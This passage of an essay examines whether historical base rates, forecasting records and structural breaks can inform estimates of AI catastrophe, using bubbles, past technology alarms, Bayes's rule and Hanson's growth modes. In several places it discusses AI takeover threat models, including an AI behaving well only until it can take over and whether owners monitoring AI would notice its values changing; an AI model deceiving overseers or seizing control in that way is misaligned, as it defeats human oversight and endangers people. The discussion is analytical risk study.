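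In these cases people assumed that because the technology was new, investors would not lose money as they had in earlier booms. They were right that the technology was new, but investors still lost money. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* models how this can happen even when nobody is foolish. At first, investors do not know how productive the technology will be, but it is used on such a small scale that the uncertainty affects only a few companies. As the technology spreads, the same uncertainty comes to affect the whole economy. Investors cannot avoid that risk by holding a variety of shares, so they pay less for the companies that carry it, and prices fall. The model's predictions fit American data on railroads before the Civil War and on the internet around 2000.

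Electric lighting shows how little a crash can depend on a technology's novelty. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. Rich local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which had no liquid market, and no bubble formed. Three years later a company founded to sell the same lighting system in Britain became part of a speculative bubble in London, where electrical companies attracted about £7 million in five months. Traders on the London exchange settled their accounts only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they could not afford.

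A technology can also be new and important without exciting investors. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, although it transformed the treatment of diabetic children. Some innovations that were likely to produce bubbles under their theory did not.

Steam power freed factories from dependence on muscle, wind and falling water, and it contributed to a lasting rise in the rate of economic growth. A forecaster in 1750 who relied on centuries of slow growth would have badly underestimated later growth. But Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, a boom in a steam-powered technology, still ended in a crash. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that, relative to the British economy, the mania was several times larger than the dot-com bubble.

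The atomic bomb is the clearest case of an unprecedented weapon. The heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War weighed about ten tons, while the Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. Its designers had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein, whose committee issued the 1946 warning on Miron's list, wrote that year that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". He was right about the power, but the destruction his committee forecast has not happened.

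When pessimists cite steam, electricity and the bomb, they show that technologies can break with the past, but not that forecasts based on such a break come true. A forecaster also has to identify which old pattern the new technology will end.

### Did earlier alarms claim to be without precedent?

In their reply, the optimists assume that people who raised false alarms about technology also said their case was different. This can be checked for particular alarms.

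Railways only partly fit the assumption. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers to sudden violence. Nobody had ever traveled so fast, but the fear was mistaken. However, neither "railway madness" nor the fears about jobs were about human extinction.

Recombinant DNA is a much better match. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, and in 1974 a group of them asked their colleagues to suspend some of the experiments. George Wald, a Nobel laureate in medicine, wrote in 1976 that the technology posed problems unprecedented in the history of life on Earth. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff pointed out that people can stop splitting the atom but cannot recall a new form of life. These were eminent scientists, and they explained how irreversible harm could occur if an engineered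 organism escaped and multiplied. Fifty years later no engineered organism is known to have caused such a disaster.

Some biologists in that dispute questioned the novelty itself, pointing out that bacteria exchange genes in nature all the time. Laboratories also began under strict safety rules, which regulators relaxed as experiments turned out to be harmless. Biologists settled the dispute this way, rather than by counting earlier false alarms. The rules may have prevented some accidents at first, but they cannot explain decades of safety after regulators lifted most of them.

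Of the past alarms, the one about nanomachines, microscopic machines that could copy themselves, most closely resembles the one about AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such machines might spread faster than living things and consume them. In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the warning to robots and engineered organisms. He argued that, unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once, these could make many copies of themselves. Pessimists now say AI is new in the same kind of way.

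Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine of the kind Drexler described, so the claim about what such machines could do remains untested. Optimists therefore cannot count it as a failed alarm in the way they can count railway madness, which proved false when people rode trains and stayed sane. Drexler later argued that manufacturers would not need such machines. Anyone who gave a date for a nanomachine disaster was wrong about the date, including Yudkowsky, who expected one by 2010.

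Other false alarms involved no claim of novelty. Paul Ehrlich predicted famine, one of the oldest kinds of disaster, and argued that population was outrunning the food supply, as Thomas Malthus had in 1798. People who reject Ehrlich's forecast because food production had always caught up before are citing history against someone who also thought history supported him.

Three alarms and one counterexample are too few to estimate a success rate, and other cases could give a different impression. But these show that the optimists' assumption is true of some serious alarms and false of others.

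### What the claim is worth as evidence

Suppose it snows after 10 of 200 winter evenings, or 5%. If the commuter's colleague forecasts snow on all 200 evenings, the forecast is worthless, because the chance of snow after hearing it is still 5%. But the colleague's habit doesn't make snow less likely, and the forecast is correct on ten evenings.

Now suppose the colleague is a little more careful. He or she still forecasts snow on all 10 evenings before snow, but on only half of the 190 evenings before dry weather. The commuter therefore hears the forecast on 105 evenings, and snow follows on 10 of them. The chance of snow after a forecast of snow has risen from 5% to about 9.5%.

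Bayes's rule gives the same result for any claim:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone is to make a claim when it is true than when it is false. For the careful colleague it is 2, because he or she always forecasts snow before it snows and does so half the time before dry weather. The forecast raises the odds of snow from 10:190 to 20:190, a probability of about 9.5%.

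Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new cases in technology really do fall outside the record of earlier ones. If people are equally likely to call a case unprecedented whether or not it is, hearing the claim leaves the probability at 5%. If they are half as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, the probability rises to about 9.5%. If they are twice as likely to make it when it is false, perhaps because they have shares to sell or want attention, the probability falls to about 2.6%, and the claim is a reason to doubt that the case is unprecedented. Each figure is the probability that the record does not apply, which is different from the probability of catastrophe.

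The calculation also shows that a claim that is usually false can still be evidence in its own favor, which is easy to miss when reading Templeton's 20%. The careful colleague's forecast is wrong on 95 of 105 occasions, yet snow is nearly twice as likely as usual when the colleague forecasts it. Whether a claim is evidence for itself depends on how often people make it when it is true compared with how often they make it when it is false, and a list of false alarms can inform only the second of these rates.

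The few cases above suggest a ratio near 1. Einstein announced a real novelty, Wald announced one that proved much less dangerous than he feared, and Ehrlich raised a false alarm without claiming that anything was new. If false alarms sometimes lack the claim, the ratio could be slightly above 1, but nobody could calculate it from examples like these. The statement that AI is unprecedented should therefore, by itself, change a listener's view very little in either direction. The optimists' rejoinder is right to that extent, but it is wrong if it treats the statement as a sign that AI is ordinary.

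Raising a probability from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. People say "this time is different" too freely for the phrase to be evidence that strong, but details of the case might be. Greenwood and colleagues found that booms that crashed differed from booms that did not in ways an investor could observe at the time. In the booms that crashed, prices had accelerated more sharply and become more volatile, companies had issued more new shares, and the shares of young companies had risen more than those of old ones. Sales growth, which people would most naturally cite to show that a boom was sound, did not distinguish the two groups in the US data.

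## When should the details of a case outweigh the record of similar cases?

In the study by Greenwood and colleagues, the details of a boom helped predict whether it would crash. But people also rely on worthless details, even when they know the record of similar cases.

### Kahneman's textbook

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made this mistake in the 1970s, as he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. He had put together a team to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

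Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later, but the schools never used it.

Fox had known all this when he wrote down his estimate, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. He had taken what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view, a forecast from the details and mechanisms of the present case. Here the details were the number of chapters left and the time the finished ones had taken. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, without those details.

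*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes plans too optimistic. Anyone who calls AI unprecedented should take this tendency seriously. But Kahneman and Lovallo also require the past cases to be similar to the present one "in relevant respects", and pessimists deny that earlier technologies are similar to AI in this way. The bias also concerns optimism about one's own plans, not predictions of catastrophe.

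### Where the record works best

Fox's range turned out to be right, but Kahneman calls that a fluke and does not count it as evidence. Better evidence comes from tasks that people repeat. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students also said one day before the deadline.

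Large construction projects differ more from one another, but even an unusual one can have a useful reference class because planners make similar mistakes about them. Planners typically overestimate the demand for a new railway by 51%, according to *The outside view*, an online text on decision-making. The Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg compiled a database of major projects that planners have used to correct their estimates for Edinburgh's trams and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that this kind of correction is useful for "non-routine projects".

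The outside view has also done well in short-range forecasting of world events. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that tracking accuracy let researchers identify people and methods that did substantially better than baseline forecasts. The best of these people, called superforecasters, typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Teams of skilled forecasters can also achieve good calibration, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, though *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that calibration varies with the kind of problem.

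Even a good record of similar cases may not improve a forecast much. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets, where people bet on future events, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Correcting the prices with data from earlier markets reduced the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, by only about 2%.

In all these examples, forecasters had many past outcomes to draw on and soon found out whether they were right. Forecasters of human extinction have neither advantage.

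### Adding evidence to a base rate

Forecasters can combine the two views. Kahneman starts from the base rate and adjusts it for what is known about the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team, your best guess would be higher.

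Bayes's rule gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose that 1% of some kind of technology ends in disaster, so that 100 out of 10,000 do and 9,900 do not. An engineer finds a warning sign that appears in 80% of the disastrous ones and 4% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. The sign will appear in 80 disastrous technologies and 396 harmless ones, so a technology that shows it has an 80 in 476 chance of ending in disaster, or about 17%. The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of disaster by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99.

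The evidence has raised the probability of disaster from 1% to about 17%, so the technology is still probably harmless. To raise it from 1% to 50%, the engineer would need a likelihood ratio of 99.

A ratio of 20 is also hard to justify. No sign can appear in more than 100% of disasters, so a ratio of 20 requires that the sign appear in at most 5% of harmless cases. Forecasters can show this by counting cases, as Greenwood and colleagues did with booms, or by understanding the mechanism well. There was no record of Moon landings before the first one, but engineers could forecast a good deal about it from physics they had tested many times.

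Forecasters tend to claim a higher ratio than the evidence supports because they consider how well it fits the outcome they expect but forget to consider how often it appears without that outcome. Kahneman's team thought that writing two chapters in a year was a sign of early success. But teams that took seven years, or never finished, had presumably also written some early chapters. Kahneman adds that the first chapters were easier than the rest and that the team was probably most committed when writing them. The ratio was therefore close to 1. Similarly, one would expect eminent scientists to be alarmed if AI is dangerous, but eminent scientists were also alarmed about recombinant DNA.

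Forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once. Three signs with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27 if they are independent. If all three have the same cause, the combined ratio may be little more than 3.

A forecaster who is unsure of the ratio should account for that uncertainty too. If the ratio is equally likely to be 20 or 1, where 1 means the sign is irrelevant, the probability of disaster is the average of 17% and 1%, or about 9%.

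If no earlier technology was an agent, the record of earlier technologies is a worse guide to AI, which helps the pessimists' case. But it also means nobody can use that record to compare how often harmful and harmless technologies were agents. A likelihood ratio for agency therefore has to come from an argument about how such systems behave, or from a comparison with other kinds of agent, and it can be no more reliable than that argument or comparison.

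### The dispute over the term "outside view"

People also use "outside view" for methods that involve no record of similar cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts Bregman praises, complained about this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed things people called outside views, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a survey or a market, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

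Kokotajlo objected that these methods borrowed credibility from research on reference classes, though he accepted most of the methods themselves. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may only find the idea weird, and the listener cannot tell which. Kokotajlo recommended that people drop both terms and name the method they are using.

Some readers defended the terms, arguing that people use the methods on the outside list to find patterns and those on the inside list to find mechanisms, a useful distinction even if neither is always better. Others thought a permanent ban went too far. One suggested that "outside" is relative: citing a general trend is an outside view of someone's detailed model, and citing the history of all such trends is an outside view of the trend. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work, because people would call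 their favorite analogy a reference class even if the new case differed from the old cases more than the old cases differed from each other.

Kokotajlo's advice is worth following when arguing about AI, because the methods on his list can support opposite conclusions. The record of past technologies suggests that AI will not destroy humanity, while the trend in AI's abilities suggests that much more capable systems will arrive soon. Both are patterns from the past, so someone could call either one "the outside view".

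### A tournament on threats to humanity

Forecasts about AI also partly test whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to something new. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on particular threats. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

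By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned what AI could do, and both groups had thought the progress that occurred was unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
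|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not skeptical of every technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

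Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The success of trend extrapolation is therefore not specific to AI, and extrapolation can be badly wrong after a trend breaks.

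Later forecasts of AI have had similar problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Experts did better but also underestimated progress. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

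Todd's own forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether that would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He writes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

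People who forecast from a detailed account of AI development have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

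### What the tournament can show about catastrophe

These results are a good reason to distrust low estimates of how fast AI will improve. Someone who thought a catastrophe was unlikely mainly because powerful AI was far away should now think it more likely. But the results are much weaker evidence about what powerful AI would do.

The evidence in the table is also easy to count twice, because general improvement in language models contributed to all four results. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65. If the results were independent, that would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Because they are far from independent, the true ratio is probably closer to that for a single result, which is between 2 and 4.

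The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The correlations are weak partly because the accuracy score covers many subjects. A person can be right about the price of hydrogen without knowing anything about whether people could control a superhuman AI.

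Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely changed anyone's view. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk that events will soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern could also arise without such bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from superhuman AI has no reason to forecast a disaster before such AI exists. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may not be able to predict rare or unprecedented events well.

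### Base rates for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff's 2023 study applies the outside view to extinction itself. For each reference class, Freitas-Groff estimated how often the event led to extinction, or what share of the available resources the newcomer took. The classes include extinction threats, intelligent species, past inventions, current AI systems and faulty consumer products. Freitas-Groff also used governments and corporations as a guide to how many resources an AI might control.

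Freitas-Groff then averaged the estimates, giving the most weight to the record of newly intelligent species, less to known extinction threats and much less to everything else. The resulting probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

Much of that range comes from judgment calls, and the species class shows how large their effect can be. About half of the world's species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. If the arrival of AI is like the arrival of humans, the base rate is 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction. Dividing by eight gives about 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives 0.1%. All three calculations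 use the same extinction data and differ only in what they assume AI resembles.

The type of average matters almost as much. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean of the classes is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. A few high estimates can pull an arithmetic mean up, while very low estimates pull a geometric mean down. There is no agreed rule for choosing between them here.

Other choices are harder to see in the final figure. Freitas-Groff assumed that AI would act faster than humans did, and so compared amounts of computation to convert fifty years of AI activity into a longer period of human history. The product class uses recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, so someone had to decide which defects were comparable to a catastrophe. For past inventions, the estimate ranges from 0.6% to 6%, depending partly on whether one counts them individually or in broad categories.

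The study gives higher figures for takeover, from 5% to 60%. It measures takeover as the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. An AI could control a large share without harming people, so these figures are not probabilities of disaster. Freitas-Groff places the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment somewhere between the figures for extinction and those for takeover. This combined risk is closer to what most pessimists mean by catastrophe than extinction alone.

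In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said that Flyvbjerg would probably advise forecasters to use several reference classes and to think harder if these give different answers. Freitas-Groff's classes give vastly different estimates, which undermines claims that history supports only a negligible risk or only a very high one. Freitas-Groff calls the study a rough exercise and encourages readers to adjust the figures, preferably by asking what odds ratio each argument about AI implies.

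The starting point still matters after that adjustment. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 0.2%, but it would raise 1 in 6 to 80%. The evidence must also not already be reflected in the base rate. The species figures come from cases in which a more intelligent animal arrived, so a forecaster who starts from them cannot raise the estimate again merely because AI would be more intelligent than humans.

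## When do historical patterns stop holding?

A base rate is a guide to the future only while the process that produced the past outcomes continues. Economists call a lasting change in that process a structural break. Wars, recessions and new policies have repeatedly caused such breaks, so economists have had many chances to study how they affect forecasts.

### A jump in the average

Suppose the commuter's train takes 30 minutes on average, give or take a minute or two. Then the railway imposes a permanent speed limit on a bridge, and the average rises to 40 minutes. The commuter could forecast the old average of 30 minutes every day, or forecast that each day's journey will take as long as the previous day's. The table shows each method's error, which is the actual time minus the forecast. The journey on the day before the table starts took 30 minutes.

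| Day | Journey in minutes | Error when forecasting 30 | Error when forecasting yesterday's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 32 | +2 | +3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 28 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 31 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 (speed limit starts) | 39 | +9 | +8 |
| 7 | 42 | +12 | +3 |
| 8 | 40 | +10 | −2 |
| 9 | 38 | +8 | −2 |
| 10 | 41 | +11 | +3 |

For the first five days, the errors from forecasting 30 minutes cancel out. From day 6 they all go in the same direction, and this continues as long as the commuter relies on the old average. Adding the new journeys to the average helps only slowly. If the record holds 200 days at 30 minutes, 20 days at 40 minutes raise the average to just 30.9 minutes.

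Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that shifts in the average, more than badly specified models, are what make economic forecasts fail. Their simplest model, applied to the train, looks like this:

journey time = average + b × (passengers − usual number of passengers) + noise

A commuter who ignores passenger numbers will make larger errors, but the forecasts will still be right on average because busy and quiet days balance out. The same is true if the effect of passengers (b) changes. But if the average journey time rises from 30 to 40 minutes, forecasts will be 10 minutes too low on average, even if the commuter's model was perfect until then.

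Even someone who knew exactly why earlier technologies were harmless could be wrong about AI if that reason no longer held. But a real change can also leave the relevant average unchanged.

A shock can break some historical patterns and leave others intact, as Britain's recession of 2008–09 did. Models that fitted fifty years of data on economic growth failed badly in the recession, but Castle and colleagues found that ordinary models forecast unemployment well throughout. Output fell by 6%, the largest drop since the Second World War, while unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Castle and colleagues suggest that the fall in growth and a fall in interest rates had roughly opposite effects on unemployment. Similarly, AI could transform economic growth without changing the risk of extinction, or the reverse.

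Their remedy for breaks is to adapt quickly, as the commuter does by forecasting yesterday's time. They compare this to insurance, because it makes forecasts somewhat less accurate in normal times. In the table, forecasts using yesterday's time miss by an average of 2.2 minutes before the speed limit, while those using the old average miss by 1.2. After the speed limit, the average misses are 3.6 and 10 minutes, respectively. Trend extrapolation, which did well in the 2022 tournament, can also adapt quickly if it starts from the latest figure.

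Methods of this kind adapt only after something has gone wrong, so none of them avoids the error on day 6. A commuter who arrives late can leave earlier the next morning, but nobody could revise a forecast after human extinction. Adapting quickly would help with AI only if smaller disasters came first and people learned the right lesson from them.

To avoid the first error, a forecaster has to see the break coming. Castle and colleagues think this is possible only under demanding conditions, including that the relevant information exists in time and that the forecaster's model already uses it. The commuter, for example, could have read the railway's engineering notices. Pessimists believe their account of how goal-directed systems behave gives them similar advance information about AI.

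### Patterns that depend on behavior

Some patterns stop holding because people respond to a change in their situation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, since people may behave differently once it is in place. The usual example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

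The critique also applies to safety records. The guards at Fort Knox are part of the reason nobody has ever robbed its gold vault, so the absence of robberies doesn't show that the guards are unnecessary.

The clean record of past technologies may depend on precautions. Biologists began work on recombinant DNA under strict rules, and governments have spent decades trying to keep nuclear weapons from going off. If such efforts partly explain the record, it is a rough guide to what happens when people take a danger seriously, but a much worse guide to what would happen if they found the record reassuring and stopped taking precautions.

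Lucas was writing about people, but his point would also apply to an AI system that chose its actions to achieve a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI may behave well only until it can take over is in effect a version of the Lucas critique, and it applies only to the extent that AI systems pursue goals.

### Malthus

In 1798, Thomas Malthus published the best-known example of a model that fit the past but appeared just as the pattern it described was ending. He argued that when food becomes more plentiful, more children survive, and the population grows until there is again barely enough food for each person. Better farming therefore increases the population without making people richer. This was true of most of history up to his time, when living standards rose and fell but stayed close to subsistence for most people, while the population slowly grew.

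Malthus's pattern stopped holding after two changes. The economist Anton Korinek explained on Clearer Thinking that the Industrial Revolution moved the economy from relying mainly on land to relying mainly on labor. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can make roughly twice as many goods, whereas twice as many farmers on the same fields do not grow twice as much food. That change alone would not have ended the pattern, because the population could still have caught up with the extra output. But the pattern also depended on how families responded to rising output, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes how, from about 1880, people began to have fewer children as output rose.

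A historical pattern can stop holding even if it has held for a very long time. In 1798, a critic using only historical statistics would have had little evidence against Malthus, because the record supported him over thousands of years.

Forecasters who expect dramatic change can make the same mistake. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve on which the human population grows faster the larger it gets, reaching infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The acceleration they extrapolated soon ended. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

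### Do breaks have a base rate?

If patterns sometimes break, a forecaster could try to count the breaks and use their frequency as a base rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), does this for the world economy. Hanson found that three periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, fit estimates of world output over two million years well. The economy doubled at regular intervals within each mode, and more than a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the last. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

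| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | n/a |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls such forecasts fantastic, but adds that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. In his illustration, people first notice the new mode in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

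The precision is misleading, though. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The 6.3-year figure comes from his model, which treats the shift to industry as still incomplete. He also fitted a second model with four modes, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the first, and puts the next doubling time anywhere between about 18 days and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an earlier announcement of the work from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years, and Hanson's 2023 post *AI Risk Again* describes a doubling "every few months or faster".

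Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. This is a fair test of whether the models can follow a transition that has already begun, but it is no evidence that either could predict a new one, because the Industrial Revolution was more than a century old by 1900.

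The data are also much worse than the small errors suggest. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel called most of the evidence on growth before the modern era "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, the standard population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel was mainly criticizing the economist Michael Kremer's argument that growth sped up continuously as the population rose. But Hanson's output figures for that period rely on the same population estimates, and he had only two data points for the nearly two million years before it.

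With data this poor, it is hard even to say whether there were any breaks. Suppose that

growth rate = a × population^b

If b is zero, growth is steady. If b is above zero, growth speeds up as the population rises, and farming and industry could be stages of one long acceleration. Garfinkel fitted this equation to the population figures up to 1700 and estimated that b is between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent with either. He leans toward a break for other reasons. For one thing, if large populations cause growth to speed up, it is odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China, which had roughly 30 times as many people and was about as advanced.

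Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, thought a continuous but erratic acceleration more likely because it needs fewer assumptions to fit the data. There are therefore no breaks if Christiano is right, two if Garfinkel is, and three if Hanson is, since Hanson also counts the arrival of humans.

People who agree on the number of past breaks can still get very different base rates. Two breaks in two million years, the beginnings of farming and industry, imply a chance of 1 in 10,000 in any given century. Christiano recommends counting doublings of the economy instead of years. Hanson's figures imply about 26 doublings over the whole period, or one break for every 13. At a doubling time of 15 years, a century contains between six and seven doublings, which makes the chance of a break about 40%. Counting doublings seems more sensible if new modes of growth come from new ideas and a larger economy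 produces more ideas, but that is a theory about the causes of growth, and the history alone does not favor either unit.

There is also little reason to expect the next break to resemble the earlier ones. Holden Karnofsky finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but concedes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. Garfinkel draws a looser conclusion, that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump at some point is above 50%.

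Davidson relies more on a mechanism. For most of history, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. That loop stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, people could spend extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could accelerate again. He concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. He thinks the record of about 2% annual growth per person in the richest countries since 1900 is too short to rule out another acceleration.

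### The same history as an argument against doom

Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of the next growth mode, but he does not expect it to kill everyone. In *AI Risk Again* he argues from the same transitions. When humans, farming and industry arrived, large parts of the existing world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He also expects the next transition to last about a decade, long enough, he thinks, for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems whose aims differ from their owners'. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he puts the chance that an AI suddenly improves and takes over at much less than 1%.

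The argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that an enormous economic change must be deadly. World output has grown many millions of times over since the first humans, and the human population has grown with it.

But the history is less peaceful than Hanson's summary. Our species began as a small population in Africa, and the Neanderthals and all other kinds of human have since died out. A commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that ancient DNA has revealed many cases in which one human population replaced another. Hanson can reply that none of this was sudden by our standards, but everything else in those economies was slow too. Farming took several thousand years to spread, which is only a handful of doublings at the farming economy's growth rate. If an economy doubled every two weeks, the same number of doublings would take a few months.

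In each transition, how much outsiders shared in the gains probably depended on whether they could join it. Hunters could take up farming, and people outside Britain could buy or copy steam engines. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans to some extent but could not become modern humans. If people keep owning and directing AI systems, they could share in the growth, as countries outside Britain shared in the growth from industrialization. If AI systems came to run the new economy for themselves, the fate of the Neanderthals would be the closer precedent.

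The decade that Hanson allows for testing is also uncertain. Even with all the data up to 1900, his preferred model misdated the arrival of industry by 40 years, and he considers the timing less reliable than the growth rates. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks more broadly why we should expect extending a trend to work at all. That goes too far, since trends often do continue, but a trend based on three transitions is weak evidence.

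Three transitions are also too few to support a risk as low as Hanson's. If each had carried a 20% chance that a small group would exterminate everyone else, the chance of all three passing without an extermination would still have been about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). If the risk had been 1% each time, that chance would have been 97%. Three safe transitions are therefore less than twice as likely under the lower risk, so someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now think there is about a 65% chance that the lower one is correct.

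Hanson's estimate therefore depends mostly on his other reasons. He argues that technologies rarely advance in large jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long, and that a takeover would require an AI to do all three. He also doubts that owners who test and monitor a profitable AI would fail to notice a radical change in its values. His claims about how technologies advance can be checked against past technologies, which far outnumber past growth modes, but whether owners would notice such a change depends on how well people can monitor AI systems.

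## What can a record without a catastrophe show?

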